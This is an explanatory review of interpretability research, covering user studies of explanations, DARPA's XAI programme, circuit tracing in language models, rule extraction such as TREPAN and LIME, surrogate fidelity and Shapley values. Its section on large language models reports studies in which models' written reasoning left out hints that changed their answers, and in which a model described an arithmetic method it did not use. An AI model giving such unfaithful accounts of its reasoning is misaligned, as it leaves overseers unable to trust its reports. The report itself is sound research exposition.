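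The researchers wrote the explanations by hand as decision sets. Half the experiments were about which foods to recommend to an alien, and half were about which medicines to give it. Participants knew nothing about alien tastes or diseases, so they had to rely on the rules. Each person had to work out the system's recommendation, check a recommendation already given, and decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

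In these experiments, a new concept is a named combination of conditions. For example, the first line of a loan model might define "stretched" as "missed a payment, or debts above 40% of income", and later lines could use "stretched" without repeating the definition.

| Change to the explanation | Extra time, medicine questions | Extra time, food questions |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
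| One more term in each line's recommendation | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added eight or nine seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24. The effect of the number of concepts was statistically significant for both food and medicine. The effect of length was significant for only one of them, and the paper's text and table differ on which one. Repetition had no significant effect for either.

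People answered more slowly when concepts were named and defined separately from the rules. Writing each definition inside the rules that used it made the rules longer, but people answered about 13 seconds faster on the medicine questions and eight seconds faster on the food questions. Programmers usually name repeated expressions because this makes code shorter and easier to change. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. However, participants saw a different explanation each time, so they could not get used to the names. A doctor who works with the same model every day might find that a well-chosen concept saves time after the first week.

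None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants probably responded to difficulty by taking longer rather than making more mistakes. Questions about what would happen if one fact changed took longer than questions about the system's recommendation, and people got more of them wrong. This matters for explanations given to refused loan applicants, who are likely to ask that kind of question.

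### When seeing the model hides its mistakes

People can follow a model's rules without making better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model.

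The researchers varied whether the model used two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight that the participants could see. They also varied whether the model was clear, with its weights on the screen, or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for all the typical ones, the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in behaviour on the typical apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

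In the first experiment, each person looked at an apartment, guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Suppose somebody guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million, it predicts $1.2 million, and the person then estimates $1.1 million. If the apartment actually sold for $0.9 million, these numbers give three measures:

- The simulation error is $200,000, the distance between the person's guess of the prediction and the prediction itself.
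- The deviation is $100,000, the distance between the prediction and the person's own estimate.
- The prediction error is $200,000, the distance between the person's estimate and the sale price.

People who saw the clear model with two features had the lowest simulation error, as the researchers expected. They had only two weights to learn, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. In a pilot for a later experiment, people in this group gave estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction, apparently because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments.

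Being able to simulate the model didn't change how closely people followed it. On typical apartments, they deviated about as much from the clear model with two features as from the black box with eight. They would have been more accurate if they had followed either model exactly, but they still did better than a group with no model.

The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for the unusual combination. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to this bad prediction than people who saw the model as a black box. Seeing the weights also led to worse estimates of the sale price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

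The later experiments looked for the reason.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Did seeing the weights make large errors harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

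Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen overloaded people and made them overlook the bathrooms. Estimating the price first made people look at the apartment, and the warning pointed out the problem directly. Another possible reason is that people stick to numbers they have just written down. Those who understood the clear model had correctly guessed its high prediction, while those with a black box had guessed lower and may have stayed near their own guess. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, seeing the weights still did harm when there was no warning.

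In the third experiment, the researchers also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction. This measure, the weight of advice, is |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.0 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight didn't differ significantly between the clear model with two features and the black box with eight. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

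These participants were laypeople who received a flat payment, so a buyer with her own money at stake might have examined the apartment more carefully. They also used only one kind of model. But the effect appeared in three experiments, and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first two experiments, participants performed worst on all three measures with the clear eight-feature model, though the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards. It suggests that the combination of visible weights and many features is particularly hard to use.

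A transparent model can help experts who inspect it in advance and still distract the people who use it. The doctors in the pneumonia case found the asthma error by checking the model for errors before anyone used it, whereas the participants in this experiment had to price one apartment after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found the apartment model's weakness by inspecting its weights, which showed how much it added for a bathroom, and they designed the misleading apartments accordingly. They suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until somebody asks for them.

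### Explanations that people find convincing

Finding an explanation plausible is different from being able to use it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz and colleagues describe five crowdsourcing experiments with pairs of rules from machine-learning programs, one usually shorter than the other. People showed no strong preference for the shorter rules, and on some subjects they leaned towards the longer ones, which is evidence against the idea that simplicity makes rules convincing.

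Suppose one rule predicts default for people who have missed a payment, and another predicts it only for those who also have little in savings and recently changed jobs. Users may find the longer rule more plausible because it gives a fuller explanation. It may also be right more often when it applies, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. But it applies to fewer people, so a model made of such rules needs more of them to cover everyone. A developer who chooses the explanations that users find most plausible may end up with a larger model that is harder to check.

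Lage and colleagues cite a similar problem in a study of software that helps doctors make decisions. Very detailed explanations increased users' trust but also led them to rely on the software too much. With short explanations or none, users didn't over-rely on it, but they trusted it less. Neither outcome is the appropriate trust that DARPA wanted, and researchers can't distinguish appropriate trust from over-reliance by asking people only whether they trust a system.

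In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues tested the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability in public policy. They found that transparent models were no easier to explain to people than opaque ones. Like the apartment experiments, this is a reason not to judge how understandable a model is by its type alone. The two kinds of model still differ, because an explanation of an opaque model can be easy to follow but wrong about the model.

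The explanation people need also depends on what they want to know. Liao and Varshney report that Liao and her collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 applications of machine learning and collected more than 50 questions that users ask. Some concern the model's logic, such as why it made one prediction and not another. Others concern how well the system performs, what data it learned from, or what users can do with its output. People can't answer these by reading the model, even if it is a tree with only five leaves. A person's questions may also change over time. A doctor may want an overview when she first gets a program that predicts patients' risks, and later the reasons for one patient's score.

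### What DARPA's programme delivered

DARPA's programme ended in 2021, after its researchers had run studies with about 12,700 participants. About 1,900 took part under supervision, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 took part on their own, for example through Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Much of what the researchers learned was about how to run such experiments. The programme's managers concluded that studies with users were still the best way to test an explanation, and that teams did best when they combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in how people use computers.

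DARPA originally planned for every team to test its system on one of two common problems, but decided it would learn more from a wider range of tasks. The Naval Research Laboratory developed a scoring system that rated how well each team designed its study, including the choice of task, users and measurements. This probably improved the individual experiments, but a good score doesn't show that the explanation worked. The teams also used different tasks, so their results are hard to compare, and the 12,700 participants are not one large test of whether explanations help.

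The programme began by assuming a tension between accuracy and explainability, but at the end its managers reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. Training a system to produce explanations gives it extra information to learn from. For example, a network trained to explain its bird identifications, like the one Hendricks and colleagues trained, may learn to use the bird's crown and ignore the tree behind it, which could plausibly make it more accurate.

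The managers conceded that it may not work in all cases, and that researchers still had to find out when it does. They gave no overall figure for the gain. The argument covers only explanations that are part of the training, not post-hoc ones. A gain in accuracy also wouldn't show that the explanations correctly describe how the network works.

Some goals proved too ambitious. The team of psychologists was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the other teams' results, but it produced only descriptive models. These set out the stages of explanation but did not calculate how well a given explanation would work, so developers still had to test each one on people. The managers also said that there was no universal solution, because a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They considered a system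 that could automatically adapt its explanations to such different users still well beyond the state of the art.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, found that people trusted a system that gave explanations even more when it could also take their advice. A user who can correct a system may have less need to understand every part of it. But greater trust doesn't by itself show that people became better at noticing when the system was wrong.

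### Large language models

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Many of these models have billions of adjustable numbers. Reading 70 billion of them at one per second would take more than 2,000 years, so researchers have to study these models in parts or case by case.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe a way to trace how a language model produces its next token. They train a second network to imitate parts of the model using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. XNNTab does much the same for a far smaller network. The researchers interpret each feature from the texts that activate it. For a single prompt, they then calculate how strongly the active features influence each other and the next token, and draw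 the strongest connections as a graph.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This experiment makes the graph much more convincing than a plausible story would be, because the researchers used it to predict the effect of changing the model.

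The researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a graph covered only a small part of what the model computed. The second network is also an imperfect copy. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. For individual prompts, the researchers add a correction that makes the outputs match, but the correction itself is unexplained. The method also leaves out how the model computes the weight it gives each earlier word, so it can miss the most important step.

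A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. Anyone can read this text, and on long problems it is part of the computation, because the model uses what it already wrote to choose the next token. But the text may not describe what happens inside the network. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, circuit tracing showed one path that estimated the approximate total and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

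*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic study, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

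A reader learns something useful by finding the hint in the reasoning, but can't conclude from its absence that the hint had no effect. A language model could likewise write a sensible paragraph about a refused loan applicant's debts and leave out the fact that decided her case. The percentages come from models released in early 2025 and from hints that the researchers planted, so they may differ for newer models or ordinary questions.

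## Extraction methods and tests of their fidelity

If a bank's neural network is too large to read, its staff can look for a small decision tree or a few rules that give nearly the same answers, and read those instead. Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s. Rudin objects that the explanation is wrong wherever this surrogate differs from the network. Users therefore need to know how often the two differ, and in which cases.

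### Reading the units or querying the network

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) groups rule-extraction methods by translucency, or how much of the network's internal structure they use. Decompositional methods find rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods do some of both. Three of the six later surveys listed in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) use these groups unchanged.

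*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists five criteria for rule extraction methods: translucency, the language of the rules, their quality, the computing needed to extract them, and portability, meaning whether a method works on different kinds of network. *Understanding the data* divides quality into accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if repeated training and extraction produce rules that classify new cases the same way.

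Suppose a decompositional method analyses a hidden unit in the loan network that has three yes-or-no inputs: a missed payment (weight 3), debts above 40% of income (weight 3) and two years or less in the same job (weight 2). If the unit becomes active when the weights of the "yes" inputs total more than 4, it needs any two of the three. The method can write this as a rule and then treat the unit as a yes-or-no input to the next layer.

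Real units usually have graded outputs, so treating them as switches is an approximation. Craven and Shavlik add in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that methods of this type typically produce rule sets far too complex to understand. The search can also take too long, since three inputs have eight combinations but 100 inputs have about 10³⁰. According to *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), the running time of KT, a decompositional method, grows exponentially, so KT can't handle deep networks.

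Hailesilassie (2016) still found few studies of rule extraction from deep networks. That same year, *DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, presented a decompositional method for networks with several hidden layers. According to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), the method extracts rules for each layer and then merges them into rules about the original features. Merging can multiply the number of rules. Suppose an output rule has two conditions, each about a unit in the second hidden layer. If any of three rules can activate each unit, and each of those rules has two conditions about the layer below, the output rule expands into 729 rules about the features before simplification.

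In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrain a deep network to make rules easier to extract from it. The rules then describe the retrained network, so a bank that keeps using the original would have to check that the two networks still make the same decisions.

### How TREPAN builds a tree

TREPAN, a pedagogical method that Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, trains a decision tree much as CART does, but on the network's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. If an applicant defaulted but the network had predicted that she would repay, TREPAN uses "will repay" as the correct answer. The network serves as an oracle that TREPAN can query about any case, including invented ones.

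TREPAN adds one test at a time, at the node where it could gain the most fidelity. It gives each node this score:

score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

TREPAN scores each node by multiplying its reach by one minus its fidelity, and expands the node with the highest score first. Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node. Fidelity here is the share of those cases on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose a network sorts applicants into ten risk grades. A node that 40% of applicants reach, with 70% fidelity, scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. A node that 10% reach, with 20% fidelity, scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. TREPAN expands the first node before the second, even though the tree agrees with the network much less often at the second.

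An ordinary decision-tree algorithm chooses each test using only the training cases that reach the node. In a tree trained on 300 patients, a node four levels down may hold about 20 of them, which is too few to choose well. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases for each test and generates more when there are too few. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, ensures that the new case satisfies the tests on the path to the node, and uses the network to label it.

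TREPAN starts with the best test on a single feature and tries to extend it to an M-of-N test, which a case passes by meeting at least M of N conditions. At each step, it adds a condition and either keeps M the same or raises M by one. Starting from "missed a payment", it might arrive at "at least two of these three: missed a payment, debts above 40% of income, two years or less in the job". The hidden unit above follows this rule. Expressing it with only "and" and "or" would take three pairs of conditions.

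A node becomes a leaf when nearly all the cases that reach it get the same prediction. Craven and Shavlik required more than a 95% chance that at least 95% of the cases belonged to the most common class. They also limited each tree to 15 tests, the number in a complete tree with 16 leaves.

TREPAN was tested on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, finding promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts), finding DNA that codes for proteins, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. C4.5, a standard tree-building program, learned from the data directly.

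| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 tests | TREPAN tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every problem, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters problem. The extra cases that the network labelled probably helped. M-of-N tests can't be the whole reason, because another program that used them but learned from the data alone also did worse than TREPAN. Extraction can therefore be a good way to train a transparent model that replaces the network. But the networks were 1.4 to 3.0 points more accurate than the extracted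 trees.

The trees are small, but each test can contain several conditions. The protein-coding tree has 10 tests and 36 conditions. Craven and Shavlik took such counts as a sign that people would understand the trees, but did not test this with readers.

### Why fidelity and accuracy differ

Suppose a classifier with two possible answers is right on 90 of 100 test cases, and its surrogate agrees with it on 94. In each of the six disagreements, exactly one of the two models is right. With a fidelity of 94%, the surrogate's accuracy can therefore range from 84%, if the classifier is right in all six, to 96%, if the surrogate is.

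On the promoter data, for example, TREPAN's tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of the cases and was 3.0 points less accurate, so the network alone was right on about 8.7% of the cases and the tree alone on about 5.7%. The tree was therefore right in about two of every five disagreements, which are improvements for someone who wants good predictions but errors for someone who wants to know what the network does.

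A surrogate can have high fidelity and still lose what made the original model accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied surrogates of neural networks that predict numbers, and measured fidelity as the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces (R²). In several cases, surrogates with high fidelity predicted the real outcomes worse than linear models trained directly on the data. The small part of the network's behaviour that a surrogate misses may be what made the network better than a linear model.

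### LIME and extraction around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the system by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that DARPA used as its example of model induction. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* counts it as pedagogical extraction because it only needs to query the model. Unlike TREPAN, which describes the whole model, LIME describes it only near one case.

To explain one applicant's refusal, LIME fits a weighted sum of features to the network's outputs for altered copies of her application. It gives each copy a weight according to its distance d from the original, for example:

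weight = exp(−d²/σ²)

The setting σ determines the size of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02, so errors on close copies count far more than errors on distant ones. The fitted sum is sparse, meaning that most features have a coefficient of zero.

The size of the neighbourhood can change the explanation a great deal. Suppose the network predicts a 20% risk for applicants with debts of up to 30% of their income. Above that level, the risk rises by four points for each extra percentage point of debt until it reaches 60% at debts of 40%, where it stays. The applicant's debts are 35% of her income. If LIME uses only debts between 32% and 38%, it reports four points of risk per point of debt. If it gives equal weight to all debts between 15% and 55%, it reports about 1.5. Both numbers describe the network correctly,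 but only someone who knows the neighbourhood can interpret them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that developers state the neighbourhood and the share of test cases for which the local surrogate fits acceptably.

Researchers also measure local fidelity differently from TREPAN's global fidelity, which is the share of cases on which the two models agree. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² on altered copies of a case. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) generates 50,000 artificial cases within a set radius and reports the typical distance between the two models' predicted probabilities. A local fidelity of 0.95 therefore cannot be compared with a global fidelity of 95%.

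### Long extractions and long descriptions

"Length" can refer to how long an extraction takes or to how long the extracted description is. Extraction time depends on the number of queries, the number of passes the program makes through the network's layers, and any retraining. TREPAN uses at least 15,000 cases for a tree with 15 tests, but it builds the tree only once. If LIME uses 1,000 copies per applicant, it reaches 15,000 after 15 applicants and needs another 1,000 for each additional applicant.

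*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 ways of turning a random forest of 500 trees into something readable, using 67 real data sets and 11 simulations. The table covers four of these methods in the simulations where the task was to predict a number.

| Method | Median computing time | Length of the description |
|---|---|---|
| OC-CART: fit an ordinary tree to the forest's predictions | Under 9 seconds | Generally under 10 tests |
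| MRT: pick the forest's most typical tree | Under 9 seconds | Up to 671 tests |
| SLIM: fit a tree with a linear model at each leaf | 1.1 minutes | Generally under 10 tests, plus the linear models |
| ART: build a new tree that resembles the forest's trees | 2.6 minutes | 3 or 4 tests |

The slowest method produced the shortest description, and one of the faster methods produced by far the longest. These running times are short, but ART exceeded the 24-hour limit on two of the real data sets.

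SLIM imitated the forest's predictions best on 23 of the 28 real data sets with a numerical target. On the 39 classification data sets, where SLIM was not available, inTrees had the best average rank. It collects rules from the forest's branches and keeps the most accurate ones. SLIM uses only the forest's predictions, and inTrees uses its internal structure, so neither approach is clearly better. The main results are ranks, which don't show how large the differences were, and Mairhöfer and colleagues did not tune the methods for each data set. An earlier comparison, *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, scored five rule extractors on eight measures and found too little evidence to call any of them superior.

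Perfect fidelity is possible for tree ensembles, but the extracted tree can be very large. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted model can be turned into a single tree that always makes the same predictions. Suppose 21 one-question trees, each about a different yes-or-no feature, decide by majority vote. A single tree must keep testing features until one side has 11 votes, so it needs 705,432 leaves. An M-of-N test, "at least 11 of these 21", expresses the same decision in one line. The language of the rules, one of the criteria from 1995, can therefore matter more to the reader than the extraction program does.

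When an exact copy is too long, the user has to accept a less faithful one. The same survey points out that programs for optimal trees can produce such copies too, if the user replaces the true outcomes in the data with the opaque model's predictions. GOSDT's penalty for each leaf then sets how much fidelity the user gives up for a smaller tree.

Large language models can also extract surrogates, which tend to be faithful but long. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a calculator that returned a medical model's predictions for any patient the language model described. GPT-6 Astra had to write a surrogate made of weighted features, bends at thresholds and products of two features. A run took a median of 16 minutes and 12 calls to the calculator, each of which could cover many patients.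 The surrogates had an average R² of 0.976 and a median of 128 terms, compared with 0.959 and 42 for a simpler surrogate that an analyst fitted. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not take in such a long description at a glance.

They also tested whether access to a model's internals helps. For two neural networks, the surrogates had an average R² of 0.951 when the language model could see the weights and 0.947 when it could only send queries. The difference is tiny, but two small networks are limited evidence.

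### Different trees from the same model

TREPAN and LIME both generate random cases, so running either one twice on the same model can produce different explanations. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, measured this variation in trees extracted from a random forest that predicts diabetes. They extracted ten trees, compared every pair, and counted how often nodes in the same position used the same feature and threshold.

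Their program generates only cases that reach the node it is working on. An older method, born-again trees, generates cases of every kind and discards those that don't reach the node, so if one case in 1,000 gets there, it has to generate about a million to keep 1,000. With 2,000 cases per node, 52% of the positions matched between runs of the new program and 22% between runs of the old one. With 20,000 cases, the figures were 67% and 25%.

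Even the better program changed a third of the tree from run to run. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough cases, its tree converges to the one a greedy algorithm would build from unlimited data. But if the user limits the tree to a small size, it may still be a poor copy of the forest.

They also compared their trees with CART's on other problems. They report fidelity as an F1 score that treats the opaque model's predictions as the truth, so the figures are not the share of cases in which a tree and the model agree.

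| Opaque model | F1 on real outcomes | Fidelity of their tree | Fidelity of CART's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease, random forest | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Skin disease, neural network | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer, random forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer, neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

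The gain over CART was largest for the prostate cancer forest, whose data set has only 97 patients. Generated cases should help most when real ones are scarce. The diabetes forest, which Bastani and colleagues studied most closely, had an F1 score of 0.24 on real outcomes, so a tree that faithfully shows what this forest does is still a poor guide to who gets diabetes.

In one study, 46 graduate students who knew machine learning answered questions about the 31-node diabetes tree at least as accurately as questions about a much shorter rule list. One question about the list required noticing that only its first three lines applied to patients on arthritis medication, and 65% answered it correctly. For the matching question about the tree, 91% did. The researchers also checked four of the answers against the forest itself. The tree's answers matched the forest's in all four cases, and the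 rule list's in three.

For local surrogates, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* measures regularity, which is high when similar cases get similar explanations. However, the network may treat two nearly identical applicants very differently, for instance if a threshold lies between them. Completely different explanations for the two would look unreliable, but similar ones would hide a real difference in how the network treats them.

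### Queries about people who could not exist

TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately, so it can generate impossible applicants. Suppose 10% of a bank's applicants are under 22 and another 10% have been in the same job for more than 20 years. At a node for applicants under 22, about 100 of every 1,000 generated applicants will have held their job since before they were two years old. The network was not trained on any such applicants, so its predictions for them are close to arbitrary, and TREPAN may use up one of its 15 tests describing them.

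Bastani and colleagues reduce the problem by fitting a mixture of distributions to the training data. One might cover young applicants with short work histories and another older applicants with long ones. Within each distribution, the program still draws the features separately. They list more realistic distributions as future work.

Measuring fidelity on real cases is a partial safeguard. Craven and Shavlik did this, so TREPAN could waste tests on invented applicants, but they could not inflate its fidelity score. Local methods often lack this safeguard. Both local measures described above use artificial cases, so a surrogate can score well by imitating the network's behaviour on invented applicants. Using real cases would be hard, because few applicants closely resemble any given one.

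### Rare cases behind a high average

Suppose a network flags 200 of 10,000 loan applications as fraudulent, and an extracted tree never flags any. The tree has a fidelity of 98% but is useless for understanding fraud. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes how to avoid this problem by calculating fidelity separately for each class. The tree would then score 100% on ordinary applications and 0% on flagged ones.

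Rare groups are harder to spot when they don't form a class of their own. *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that a global surrogate may smooth over regions where the model behaves differently, and advises developers to flag the regions where it is unreliable. TREPAN's formula makes such smoothing likely. A group that makes up 1% of cases can score at most 0.01, even if the tree is wrong about all of them, so TREPAN would expand first a node that 10% of cases reach with 89% fidelity, which scores 0.011 (0.1 × 0.11).

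*ReasonX* (2026) uses the estimated fidelity at each leaf of a surrogate tree, so an applicant's explanation can include the estimate for people on the same path through the tree. The estimate needs enough test cases to be reliable. If the tree and the network agree on all 20 test cases in a leaf, the true fidelity there could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. A leaf's fidelity also doesn't show whether the tree has mixed a small group in with a larger one.

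A surrogate can sometimes reveal an effect that is confined to a subgroup. Bastani and colleagues' tree showed that among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted a low risk of diabetes for those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and received advice about diabetes, while the others might not have known they were at risk. A hospital that relied on the forest could have withheld preventive care from people who needed it, much as in the asthma case. None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features, because the effect appeared only within the subgroup.

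Liu and Yang tested the search for such problems on models with known flaws. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, made 24 copies, and planted one flaw in each copy, such as a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low or a risk factor whose effect was reversed. GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times using only queries and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. One of the flaws it found, a reversed effect of unconsciousness, changed the predictions for only 1% of patients.

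All three failures involved the smallest reversed effect, which was in a logistic regression. The language model's surrogates had an average R² of at least 0.962 for each logistic regression, so high fidelity did not guarantee that it would report the flaw. The prompt described the three kinds of problem to look for, which made the flaws easier to find than unknown ones would be. A script written by people who knew those kinds found all 24.

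The audits also reported many doubtful problems. Of the 1,089 that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of these were real effects that were too small or too local to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. Anyone who uses these reports has to check each problem by querying the model again.

### The same predictions for different reasons

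Chen and colleagues' objection that an explanation may match a model's prediction for different reasons also applies to surrogates. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared the features each surrogate used with those in the forest's trees. In one simulation, where the outcome depended on a combination of two features, RuleFit came closest to the forest's predictions but used noticeably different features. On the real data sets with a numerical target, MRT used similar features to the forest because it is one of the forest's own trees, but its predictions were comparatively far from the forest's.

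An extracted tree can match a network's decisions while using different inputs, which matters when someone acts on the explanation. Suppose applicants with high incomes usually have large savings, and the network uses income while the tree uses savings. The two agree on nearly every real applicant, so fidelity is high. But a refused applicant who saves more because of the tree, without earning more, will be refused again.

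The bank can find out by raising the savings in her application, leaving her income unchanged, and running the application through the network. A large enough increase would describe someone unlike any real applicant, so the network's answer may be unreliable. More realistic queries avoid this problem, but they change income and savings together, so the bank can't tell which of the two the network uses.

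## Model type and tests of feature attributions

A method that only queries a model works on any type, but it has to infer from outputs what it could otherwise read from the model's structure. A method written for one family, such as tree ensembles or neural networks, can use that structure to calculate faster or to describe parts of the model that outputs don't reveal. However, it fails when a developer switches to another family, and sometimes when the developer only changes the design within a family. For example, a program can estimate Shapley values for any model, but can calculate them quickly and exactly for trees.

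### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a prediction, the features are the players. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the output that each feature causes when it joins. For feature i out of M features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

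The sum covers every subset S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Suppose an applicant has missed a payment (A) and has high debts (B). The model predicts a default risk of 0.10 with neither fact, 0.30 with only A, 0.20 with only B and 0.60 with both. Adding A first raises the risk by 0.20, and adding it second raises it by 0.40, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. Adding B raises the risk by 0.10 or 0.30, so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, the difference between 0.60 and 0.10. But they don't show that 0.20 of this increase arises only when both facts are present. The formula splits that 0.20 equally between A and B.

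A set of M features has 2^M subsets, so 30 features have 1,073,741,824. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, which work with any model, use only a sample of the subsets or feature orders, so their results are estimates that can vary from run to run.

### What the structure of a tree saves

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents TreeSHAP, which computes exact values for trees without trying every subset. A tree with 32 leaves has at most 32 different outputs, so TreeSHAP only needs the share of subsets that ends up at each leaf. It calculates these shares for all subsets at once as it moves down the tree. If a question concerns a feature in the subset, the applicant's answer determines the branch. If the feature is missing, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each. It keeps separate totals for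 subsets of different sizes because the weights in the formula depend on size.

When a model adds up the outputs of its trees, its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values, so TreeSHAP can handle one tree at a time. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is 400,000 steps, apart from a constant factor. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) replaces D² with D, which reduces this to 80,000. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports that TreeSHAP's results matched those of the slow method on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features, where trying every subset of features is still practical. The shortcut doesn't work on neural networks because they have no leaves.

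*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions of TreeSHAP that define a missing feature differently and give different answers when features are correlated. The path-dependent version uses the shares of training cases at each branch, as above. The interventional version fills in missing features with values from a reference set of real cases.

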